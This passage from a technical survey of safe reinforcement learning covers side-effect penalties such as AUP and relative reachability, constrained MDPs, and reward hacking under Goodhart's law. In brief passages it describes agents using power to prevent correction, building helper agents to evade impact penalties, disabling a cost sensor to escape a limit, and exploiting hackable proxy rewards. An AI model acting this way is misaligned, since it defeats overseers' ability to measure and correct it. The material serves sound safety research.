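Most tests of these methods, which date from 2018 to 2020, used gridworlds with a few dozen states, each built to expose one fault. In the 2018 experiments, a score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one. In one task, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner from which it could never retrieve the box. An agent penalised only for the difficulty of return scored 0 with every baseline, because both pushes made the starting state unreachable. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. In the sushi restaurant, these two scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

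Turner and colleagues ran AUP on five such worlds. With the stepwise baseline, simulated inaction and the absolute value, it passed all five. Without simulated inaction, it failed the test of leaving the off-switch alone. It also failed that test when it penalised only losses, since an agent that avoids shutdown loses no auxiliary value. The 2018 form of relative reachability, with a baseline from the start, failed the off-switch and offsetting tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass with their design choices. The auxiliary rewards were random, and five were enough in the box world.

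Krakovna and colleagues counted unwanted acts per episode for the future-task method. The last column covers a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, in which the agent can reach the coins faster by wedging boxes against walls.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Boxes wedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
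| Future tasks, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, filtered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These calculations are exact, and they ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. Estimating the reachabilities with a neural network made that puzzle feasible, but the agent still wedged about one box per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

### AUP in SafeLife

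SafeLife, a much harder test, is built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, and small disturbances can spread chaotically. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), who introduced it in *SafeLife 1.0*, thought relative reachability and AUP both needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in SafeLife, with billions of states instead of dozens.

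The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward did not depend on the green patterns also on the grid, and the side-effect score measured how much the agent had disturbed them. Random auxiliary rewards over so many states would have been infeasible to learn, so Turner and colleagues used a single one. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress its observations into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could attain, and 3.9 million steps learning its task with the AUP penalty. They compared this agent with one trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

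| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, even one arbitrary reward helped. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because the best attainable values of different rewards rise and fall together. The geometry partly supports this, because an action that only removes members from F(s) cannot raise any reward's maximum, and it lowers the maximum of every reward whose best futures it removes. But the choice of auxiliary reward mattered. When Turner and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random projection of the image, side effects fell by 48% in the last task and only slightly or not at all in the others.

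The size of the benefit also varied. In a second set of runs on the easy building task, the same settings led to just over half as many side effects as PPO, compared with 28% in the first set. Large values of λ made the agent stop moving. An agent trained with a cruder penalty on any change from the starting grid disturbed fewer green cells than AUP in two of the tasks, but earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, it usually earned none. All agents were scored on the environments they had trained in.

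### A penalty derived from a later task

Penalties of this kind seem ad hoc, each added after someone thinks of a new fault. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) ask what problem these penalties are meant to solve. In their model, a human knows the true reward function, and the agent has only a probability distribution over candidates. The human reveals the true function at a random step t, and the agent learns nothing about it before then.

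After step t the agent should simply follow the best policy for the revealed reward. Before t it can do no better than to use the average reward R̄(s) over the candidates. Its expected score, on the normalised scale, is therefore the average over t of

(1−γ) Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ), summed over steps i from 0 to t, plus γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ).

The agent trades reward now against the POWER it will have when the human speaks. If the human speaks with the same probability p at every step, the waiting phase becomes an ordinary MDP with reward

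(1−p) R̄(s) + p E[V_r(s)]

and discount factor (1−p)γ, where E averages over the candidate rewards. This is a large simplification, since planning under hidden information is in general far harder than solving an MDP. It also gives the penalty's weight a meaning, because the importance of keeping options open grows with p.

In the four-state example, let the rewards of A and B be uniform on [0,1] and let Off's average reward be m. An agent that will never learn more should go to Off if m is above 0.5. With p = 0.1, waiting in Off is worth 0.9m + 0.1 × 10m = 1.9m and waiting in A or B is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6.5 = 1.1, so the agent should go to Off only if m is above 0.579. If the agent is certain to learn the true reward after one step, the threshold rises to 0.65.

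Turner and colleagues used the model to test AUP in two gridworlds, revealing the true reward at step 10 of 20. They drew 1,000 random true rewards. In the box world, AUP scored higher than an agent without a penalty for 78% of them. In the other world, where the agent could bump into a pacing human, AUP scored higher for only 49%, and Turner and colleagues don't know why the results differ. When the true reward punished the side effect, AUP was ahead by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds. When they reversed the sign of that reward, making the side effect desirable, AUP was behind by only 2 and 20 points, because it could still cause the effect after step 10.

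So AUP does well by this standard, but the model doesn't yield AUP. AUP uses an absolute value and a baseline, while the model's solution contains no absolute value and needs no baseline. Turner and colleagues say that choosing these remains "more of an art than a science". The gap matters because the future-task reward without its filter is, to a close approximation, a special case of the model's solution, and the agent with that reward took the customer's sushi. A defender of the model could reply that the distribution was wrong, since some of the candidate rewards should reflect the customer eating if people want that. But then somebody has to think of including the customer, and the hope was to avoid having to list such concerns.

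The other gap is that the model rewards gains in POWER, while AUP penalises them. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might use its POWER to prevent correction. Their model rules out this danger because the correction always arrives, whatever the agent does. AUP's absolute value was meant to address this danger.

### Objections and newer uses

Relative reachability counts states, so Dreamland, Thorstad's large group of harmless shutdown states, is a problem for it too. In the four-state example, the penalty is 0.475 for going to Off when A is the default and 0.25 for going to A when Off is the default. If four connected Dreamland states replace Off, the penalties become 0.271 and 0.529, so staying on looks like the larger side effect. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning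 the weights from human feedback. That seems right to me, although it gives up part of the original aim of needing little human input.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a different objection, that AUP and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options rather than other people's. This hardly matters for the vase, since a broken vase is lost to everyone. But a robot that locks a person out of a room and keeps the key has closed off the person's futures and almost none of its own. The paper instead limits harm to the people affected and lets the agent pursue its objective only within that limit.

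An agent might also get around a penalty meant to limit its power by building a second agent, according to an argument reviewed in *Low impact agency* (2023). F(s) describes what the first agent's policies can bring about and treats the second agent as part of the environment, so a powerful helper need not enlarge the first agent's options. This gets around penalties on gaining ability, but not penalties on losing it. One could count the helper's actions as the agent's own, but that would require a general definition of a helper. Turner's dissertation, which collects the work on AUP, states that it offers no method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

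Even if nobody games the penalties, penalizing each system's impact may not limit their total impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) noted in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that many low-impact systems could together have a large impact.

Computation was the main obstacle early on, because exact relative reachability requires calculating a number for every pair of states. AUP needs only one learned value function per auxiliary reward, and experiments in SafeLife showed that one auxiliary reward can be enough.

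Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of AUP for an assistant that should accept correction and shutdown. The assistant has five objectives in strict order: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch usable, tell the truth, have low impact, and do the task. Because the assistant cannot see the whole state, the low-impact objective compares its beliefs before and after an action:

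(1/k) Σ |E[uᵢ before] − E[uᵢ after]|,

where each uᵢ assigns the state a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. This is cheaper than AUP because it doesn't have to search over futures. But it notices a lost future only if some uᵢ was chosen to register it. It also assumes that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it is, so in a changing world it would blame the assistant for changes that other people make, much as the starting-state baseline does.

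Nayebi suggests that a language model could compute such a penalty from distances between its internal representations, and reports that this works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens. Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data, and work on extending the penalty to open-ended actions such as writing code was ongoing.

To enforce the strict ordering, Nayebi sets the weights so that any impact above a small threshold outweighs everything the assistant could gain from its task. This prevents the assistant from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but it also prevents it from making an omelette if one of the uᵢ registers broken eggs.

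## What does a limit on visits achieve that a penalty in the reward does not?

A side-effect penalty subtracts reward for damage, so an agent will still do damage whenever it gains more reward than it loses. Designers therefore have to guess the right size of penalty in advance. They could instead decide how much damage they will accept and let the agent maximise reward within that limit. An MDP with such limits is called a constrained MDP. It has one or more cost functions besides the reward, and the agent must keep the expected discounted total of each cost below a threshold. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2026) describes this as the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning, which studies how agents can learn without doing unacceptable harm.

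### A limit is one more inequality

Costs add up over time in the same way as rewards, so a policy's expected cost is also an inner product with its visits. If c(s,a) is a cost function and ℓ its limit, the agent solves the usual program over visits with one extra condition:

maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to the flow constraints, x(s,a) ≥ 0, and Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ ℓ.

This is the program from Altman's 1999 book, and each further limit adds another inequality of the same form. Geometrically, a limit cuts the occupancy polytope with a flat slice, and what remains is still a convex polytope. A cost of 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere gives a limit on the share of discounted time spent in that state. (If the limit applies to the plain discounted total, one has to multiply it by 1−γ first. Kushwaha and colleagues leave this factor out of their program, which would make every limit ten times too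 loose at γ = 0.9.)

Suppose that in the four-state example each step in A gives a reward of 0.5, each step in B gives 1, and the other states give 0. Without a limit, the agent goes on to B and scores 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.81 = 0.855. If it can spend at most 0.2 of its discounted time in B, its best score is 0.55, which it gets by spending 0.2 in B and 0.7 in A. One such policy moves from A to B with probability about 3.2% at each step and stays in B once it gets there.

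If B's reward rose from 1 to 100, a penalty of 2 per step in B would no longer keep the agent out, but the limit would still hold its visits to B to 0.2.

But this limit is weaker than it sounds. An agent that follows the 3.2% policy eventually enters B and never leaves. Late visits count for so little that an agent could wait until step 16, stay in B forever after, and still be within the limit, with only 0.185 of its discounted time spent there. The limit is also an average over runs. On reaching A, the agent could make a single random choice that sends it to B permanently with probability 25%. Its average would be 0.2, but in a quarter of runs it would spend 0.81 of its discounted time in B.

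The same is true of limits on staying switched on. If the agent may spend at most 0.2 of its time in A and B together, it goes to Off in seven runs out of nine, even though Off earns nothing, and stays on permanently in the other two.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. With a limit of 0.2 on B, the best deterministic policy in the example stays in A and scores only 0.45. The policies that go on to B or alternate between A and B exceed the limit.

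A limit on visits cuts through the polytope and creates new corners partway along the old edges. An edge between two deterministic policies consists of blends of the two, so a new corner usually belongs to a policy that randomises. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020), citing Altman, states that with n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. This is because a linear program with |S| flow equations and n limits has an optimal solution with at most |S| + n positive entries. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one of these entries, which leaves at most n for additional actions.

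The example has one limit, and the 3.2% policy randomises only in A. Another optimal policy also randomises only in A, crossing to B with probability 31.7% and always coming straight back, but it has to keep randomising for as long as it runs. In *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) describe optimal policies that randomise at most as many times along any trajectory as there are limits. One such policy draws lots once, on reaching A. An agent that can count steps doesn't need to randomise here at all. It can be in B at steps 2, 3, 8, 34 and at increasingly rare later steps, chosen so that their weights add up to exactly 0.2.

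Randomising can be hard to defend to the people affected, and Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability, for example in a self-driving car. But requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the return by as much as the whole difference between the best and the worst policy, and it makes the problem much harder to compute. A linear program can check whether any randomising policy meets the limits, but the same check for deterministic policies is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Szepesvári proves this with an agent that travels along the arrows of a network and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves its starting point. Its return equals 1/(1−γᴺ) exactly when its route passes through all N points once before repeating, and two limits can force the return to take that value. Checking whether a deterministic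 policy can meet those limits therefore means determining whether such a route exists, which is a classic hard problem.

### The right price leaves the agent indifferent

One can try to turn the limit back into a penalty. Choose a price λ ≥ 0, charge it for every unit of cost, and refund it for the allowance. The agent then maximises

Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) − λ [ Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) − ℓ ],

which is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, plus a constant. A policy that respects the limit loses nothing by this change, so the best penalised score is never below the best score under the limit. Among all prices, the one that brings the penalised score lowest is the limit's multiplier.

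In the example, the best penalised score is 0.855 − 0.61λ when λ is at most 0.5, because the agent goes on to B. When λ is higher, it is 0.45 + 0.2λ, because the agent stays in A. The two lines meet at λ = 0.5, where both give 0.55. This equals the best score under the limit, a property called strong duality. The multiplier, 0.5, is also the limit's shadow price, because allowing another 0.01 of time in B moves that time from a state worth 0.5 to one worth 1, which raises the score by 0.005.

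For finite MDPs, strong duality follows from linear programming theory. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for continuous states and actions, provided that some policy strictly satisfies every limit. The proof takes weighted averages of two policies' visits to show that the best score is a concave function of the limits. In the example, this function is 0.45 + 0.5ℓ up to ℓ = 0.81 and constant above that. The result also nearly holds for neural networks that can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, because the occupancy measures then differ by at most ε/(1−γ) in total.

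Strong duality can fail if the environment's dynamics are uncertain and the agent must meet the limit in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a duality gap.

 The gap closes when the uncertainty about the environment disappears.

Strong duality gives the right score but not the right behaviour, because no penalty makes the agent choose to spend 0.2 of its time in B. With a penalty of 0.5, a step in B is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as a step in A, so every policy that goes to A is equally good, including those that spend 0.81 of their time in B. With a penalty of 0.49 the agent goes to B and stays, and with 0.51 it never goes there.

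*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of regions A and B, and as much time as possible in region C, which it has to leave after every visit. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the task. But if the agent receives a weighted sum of rewards for the three regions, it ignores A or B, spends half its time in C, or is indifferent between all policies.

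A total ban is an exception, because any penalty above 0.5 has the same effect as limiting visits to B to zero. Designers still need to know that threshold.

### Learning under a limit

A learning agent usually knows neither the environment nor the multiplier. Primal-dual methods learn both by repeatedly improving the policy for the current penalised reward, then raising the multiplier if visits were above the limit and lowering it if they were below. In the four-state example, the agent goes to B while the multiplier is low, so the multiplier rises. Once it passes 0.5, the agent switches back to A and the multiplier falls again.

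Paternain and colleagues concluded in 2019 that such methods converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. In 2021, the same four researchers showed that the policies need not converge. Only their average over the whole run meets the limits and comes close to the best score, so one can't stop training at an arbitrary moment and keep the current policy. In their monitoring task, the penalty weight passed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000 because the agent had to relearn what to do.

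One repair is to average the policies, but the result depends on whether one averages visits or action probabilities. Suppose the agent went on to B in 24.7% of rounds and stayed in A in the rest. Averaging the visits gives exactly 0.2 in B, and converting that average back into a policy gives the 3.2% rule. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives an agent that crosses with probability 24.7% at every step and spends 0.62 of its time in B, about three times the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that, for neural networks, the average policy is hard to describe compactly without storing every network.

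An alternative method includes the penalty weight for each requirement in the state. The agent learns how to act under every possible set of weights, and the weights keep changing after training. They record how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement, so the agent switches behaviour when a shortfall becomes large. In a test in a simulated square with four regions, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in the respective regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

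Other methods try to make the last policy itself good. Szepesvári argues that most published methods adjust the penalty weight too slowly compared with the policy. In a problem with one state and two actions, the policy kept swinging between extremes when the weight changed slowly, but converged when the weight changed quickly. Even then the policy oscillated on the way, and Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the method works in general. Another method subtracts from the objective a small multiple of the squared difference between the visit frequency and its limit. In the example, at a penalty weight of 0.5, this breaks the tie in favour of policies that spend exactly 0.2 of their time in B. The squared term isn't linear in the visit frequencies, so no fixed reward for each state and action can replace it.

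### Can a single reward express a limit?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári uses constrained MDPs to argue against a strong reading of it. Any single reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so if every deterministic policy is suboptimal under a limit, no reward on the same states and actions can have the same optimal policies as the constrained problem. At best, a reward can make the constrained problem's optimal policies tie with policies that break the limit or score worse.

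The preferences behind a limit also differ from those behind a reward. With the limit of 0.2, staying in A is better than going on to B, which isn't allowed. But a lottery that goes on to B with probability 24.7% and otherwise stays in A is better than both. An agent that maximises an expected sum cannot rank them this way, because the value of a lottery always lies between the values of its prizes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify exactly what a goal must satisfy for the reward hypothesis to hold. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) places constrained MDPs in a wider class of goals that fixed rewards cannot express.

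A defender of the hypothesis has two replies. The first is that the argument keeps the states fixed, whereas Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method recovers the right behaviour with ordinary rewards once the size of the penalty is part of the state. The second is that a limit may not be what people ultimately want. Few people think that 0.199 of an agent's time in B is fine and 0.201 is unacceptable. They may set a limit because they don't know how much harm they would accept for a given gain in reward. The second reply seems plausible for many limits, but designers still have to find the right penalty, and in the example even the correct penalty doesn't produce the behaviour they asked for.

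### Plans that look wrong later

Without limits, a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal in every state it leads to, which is known as Bellman's principle. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the principle can fail when expected visits are limited. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example. With probability one half, the agent lands in a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses between earning $10 and $20 per step, and the $20 option puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average.

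At the start, the $20 option leads to an average of 15%, which is above the limit, so the agent must plan to take the $10. But if it reaches the choice, it knows it has escaped the bad region. The $20 option then leads to only 10%, which is below the limit, so taking the $10 looks like a mistake.

Chong and colleagues show that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. The bad region uses up so much of the allowance that only 5% remains at the choice, and the original plan is optimal under that stricter limit. The limit can also loosen. In another example, a person wants to spend at most 30% of the time broke, on average, and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander any winnings, since such a rare event barely affects the average. This is a serious weakness in a safety limit, because an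 agent with a limit on expected harm may be free to do almost anything in sufficiently rare situations, such as emergencies.

Haviv proposed limits that must hold with probability one. This rules out squandering the winnings. But no policy would meet the limit in Haviv's own example, because half the runs exceed 12.5% whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect, which permits the $20 option.

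A limit on visits can also fail if the agent doesn't stick to its plan. Suppose the agent in the four-state example replans at every step, each time with a fresh limit of 0.2 on its future visits to B. When it is in B, the current step uses 0.1 and the next would use 0.09, so it can plan to stay for one more step and then leave, returning only for a few brief visits much later. At the next step, it can make the same plan again. It may therefore never leave, in which case its actual visits to B come to 0.81, even though every plan it makes is within the limit. To prevent this, the agent has to keep track of how much of the limit it has already used.

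*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) gives each state its own budget. In each state, the agent must choose its actions so that the immediate cost plus the expected budget of the next state stays within the current state's budget. If the starting state's budget is within the overall limit, every policy that follows this rule also stays within that limit. The method needs a safe policy to start from, and the rule is guaranteed to allow an optimal policy only if the starting policy is close enough to an optimal one, which is hard to check.

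For some hazards, designers want a separate limit in every state, for example on how close a car may come to a pedestrian. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such limits require a separate penalty weight for each state, which means infinitely many weights when states are continuous.

### Staying within the limit while learning

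An agent may break a limit many times during training even if its final policy respects it. Researchers have made considerable theoretical progress on this problem. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) trains the agent on a slightly stricter limit than the real one, so that estimation errors don't push the final policy over the real limit. To come within ε of the best score, the method needs a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method with zero violation. Halving ε takes about 4 times as many samples instead of 32.

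*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) addresses violations during training. The agent estimates the transition probabilities, solves the linear program over visits, and adds an extra cost to actions it has rarely tried. If the extra cost is large enough, every policy the agent uses is safe with high probability. But in the four-state example, at 95% confidence, a cost that large would rule out every policy until the agent had tried each action about 6,500 times. In practice, Ma and colleagues use a smaller extra cost and adjust it according to the costs the agent incurs. This version had no violations during training in their gridworlds. In larger simulated control tasks, it reduced unsafe episodes but did not eliminate them.

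Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a stronger result for agents with several objectives and finitely many states. With high probability, every policy the agent executes respects the limits, and after T episodes the gap to the best score shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Their method is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs, and it returns the policy derived from the average of the visits. The agent must already know a policy that stays within the limits by some margin, such as a cautious rule-based driver. Otherwise, it must find one first, and the total violation is bounded by a constant instead of being zero. Avoiding all violations requires some prior knowledge, because an agent that knows nothing about the costs can't tell whether its first action is safe.

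An agent can also avoid dangerous exploration by learning only from recorded data. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) shows that such an agent can come close to the best policy within the limits if the data cover that policy's visits well enough. But when the agent approximates visits and values with restricted families of functions, the policy and penalty weights can settle into an apparent solution that isn't optimal, even if those families contain the right answer. On simulated robot tasks, the paper's method was competitive with strong existing ones. The guarantees are therefore strongest in small environments, and the evidence for larger ones is mostly fewer violations in simulation.

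### Do limits only move the specification problem?

A limit is no better than a penalty at preventing harms that its designer left out. Someone still has to choose the cost function and the threshold, and a limit on broken vases does not prevent scratched floors. The agent will also break as many vases as the limit allows whenever doing so earns more reward.

A limit does make the designers' task easier in another way. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) proposes limits as a direct way to specify behaviour, because hand-designed rewards often have unforeseen consequences. A threshold such as 20% of the time means the same thing whatever the reward is, whereas the right penalty depends on the reward and on how the environment works. If the designers underestimated the penalty needed in the four-state example and set it to 0.4, the agent would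 spend 0.81 of its time in B. If they set it to 0.6, the agent would spend no time there.

A limit also gives the agent an incentive to escape it. The agent would score 0.855 without the limit and scores 0.55 with it, so escaping would raise its score by up to 0.305. If the cost function counts only the visits to B that a sensor records, and the agent can disable the sensor, it will do so whenever that raises its score overall. A large multiplier is therefore a warning that the agent has a strong incentive to tamper with the cost measurement.

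If the measurement is accurate, however, a limit prevents some of the damage from a mistaken reward. Suppose the designers gave a step in B a reward of 1, but it is really worth −1. The agent's true score is then −0.765 without the limit and 0.15 with it, because the limit restricts visits to B however wrong the reward is.

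## Why does optimising a flawed reward eventually go wrong?

A flawed reward is often partly right, so an agent trained on it may at first do better by its designers' own standards. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, predicts that the improvement won't last. In its usual short form, the law states that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Exam results, for instance, give some indication of what students know until the students have a strong enough reason to cheat.

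The proxy reward is the one designers train the agent on, and the true reward is the one they want it to maximise. The environment alone determines the occupancy polytope, so the two rewards are two directions over the same polytope. In the four-state example, the proxy again gives 0.5 for each step in A, 1 for each step in B and nothing elsewhere. Suppose the designers mixed up A and B, and the true rewards are 1 in A and 0.5 in B.

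| Behaviour | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Off | 0 | 0 |
| Go to A and stay | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Go on to B and stay | 0.855 | 0.495 |
| Alternate between A and B | 0.663 | 0.687 |

Under both rewards, staying on is better than shutting down. They differ over what the agent should do next.

### The part of a reward that matters

Some differences between rewards don't affect behaviour. Every policy spends 0.1 of its time in Start, so changing Start's reward shifts all scores equally. Adding the same amount to the rewards of Off, A and B also shifts all scores equally, because every policy spends the remaining 0.9 of its time in those three states. Both rewards here depend only on the state, so we can use the triangle of state visits instead of the full tetrahedron. These two changes to the reward are perpendicular to that triangle.

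Projecting a reward onto the triangle removes them. The projection sets Start's reward to 0 and subtracts the average of the other three rewards from each of those three. In the order Off, A, B, the proxy (0, 0.5, 1) becomes (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and the true reward (0, 1, 0.5) becomes (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The projected angle is the angle between these two vectors. Its cosine is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, 0.25/0.5, so the angle is 60°. Without the projection, the angle would be 37°, which makes the rewards look more alike than they are.

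When rewards also depend on actions, the irrelevant changes have a simple form called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add

γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), summed over next states s′,

to the reward for taking action a in s. By the flow constraints, this changes every policy's score by the same amount, −(1−γ) Σ μ(s) Φ(s). For example, setting Φ to 1 at A and 0 elsewhere gives the agent a bonus of 0.9 for entering A, but costs it 1 for crossing to B and 0.1 for each step it stays. An agent that stays in A gains 0.1 × 0.9 and loses 0.9 × 0.1. One that goes on to B gains 0.09 and loses 0.09. Karwowski and colleagues note that the shaping terms are exactly the reward vectors perpendicular to the polytope.

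The projected angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike, and at 180° the rankings are opposite. If an agent inside the polytope changes its visits slightly in a random direction, the chance that this raises one reward and lowers the other is the angle divided by 180°. At 60°, the chance is one in three.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some policy scores higher than another under the first reward and lower under the second. If no such pair of policies exists for a proxy reward and the true reward, raising the proxy score can never lower the true score. This holds in two uninteresting cases, when the rewards are equivalent (they rank all policies alike) or when one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same score). Skalse and colleagues prove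 that there are no other cases over the set of all stationary policies, including those that randomise.

Policies that give every action a positive probability fill the interior of the polytope. From any point there, the agent can change its visits slightly in any direction within the polytope. The points with the same proxy score as that point form a flat slice through the polytope, and so do the points with the same true score. If the two slices differ, they cross, and some points between them have a higher score on one reward and a lower score on the other. If the slices coincide, the rewards are either equivalent or exactly opposed. In the example, shifting 0.01 of the agent's visits from A to B raises the proxy score by 0.005 and lowers the true score by 0.005.

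The argument needs only a small region of this kind, called an open set. It therefore still applies if we consider only competent agents, whose policies are within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, or only almost deterministic ones, whose policies nearly always take the same action in a given state.

A finite set of policies can avoid this problem because it leaves out the mixtures between them. Suppose the agent can use only deterministic policies, and the proxy gives 1 for each step in either A or B. Going to Off then scores 0 and the other three behaviours all score 0.9. This proxy gives equal scores to some policies whose true scores differ, but it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Once the agent can randomise, it does. Going on to B scores 0.9 under the proxy and 0.495 under the true reward, while going to Off in 40% of runs and staying in A in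 the rest scores 0.54 under both.

Skalse and colleagues state that for any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. To construct it, they gradually turn the true reward towards its opposite and stop at the first new tie between policies, just before any ranking reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visits must not all lie on one line. If they do, a non-trivial reward can only rank the policies in order along the line or in the opposite order, so any proxy for a non-trivial true reward is equivalent to it, hackable or trivial.

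The 2026 paper also considers an agent that has the right reward but plans with a flawed model of its environment. A policy's score is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, so the argument with flat slices no longer works. Instead, the paper compares how a policy's scores under the true and flawed models change as the policy changes. It proves that on large policy sets, a flawed model also almost inevitably reverses some rankings. Using a finite policy set does not always prevent these reversals, but the paper derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid reversals above a chosen size.

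Skalse and colleagues call unhackability "arguably too strict" a standard. A proxy fails it even if its direction differs from the true reward's by only a thousandth of a degree. A proxy also fails if its only fault is to undervalue an excellent policy that training would never find, such as one by which a dishwashing robot solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem implies that such rewards are almost certainly hackable, but showing that they cannot be safely optimised would also require some estimate of how much true reward the agent would lose.

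An unhackable proxy can still be a poor one. The proxy that gives 1 in both A and B leaves a deterministic agent indifferent between them, so the agent may well settle in B and get little more than half the best true score.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for a weaker guarantee. It uses feedback to correct a proxy reward until the policy that maximises the proxy is at least as good, under the true reward, as a given reference policy. The corrected proxy then can't reverse the true ranking of those two policies, but it may still reverse the ranking of other pairs.

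### Measuring how far off a proxy is

The distance between two reward vectors can be a badly misleading measure of a proxy's error. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far away without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that avoid this problem. A STARC metric removes the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking, rescales what remains to a standard length, and then measures the distance. Every such metric agrees with the projected angle up to constant factors.

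STARC metrics bound regret, which here means the true score an agent could lose by switching to a policy that the proxy ranks at least as high. In the example, staying in A has a proxy score of 0.45 and a true score of 0.9. Going to Off in 47% of runs and on to B in the rest has the same proxy score, but a true score of 0.26. This is the worst possible switch, and it loses 71% of the range of true scores. Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss, as a share of that range, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. But the constants depend on the environment, so the same distance can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another.

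Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. A STARC metric correlated at 0.856 with the regret of optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier metric that ignores the environment's dynamics. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the alternative rewards in the expected order.

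### Climbing, then turning

The angle shows how much could go wrong, but it doesn't explain why training on the proxy often raises the true reward at first. Karwowski and colleagues explain this by following the agent's visits through the polytope during training. They assume that training roughly follows steepest ascent, which moves the visits in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest. Inside the polytope, that is the direction of the projected proxy. If it is less than 90° from the projected true reward, both scores rise.

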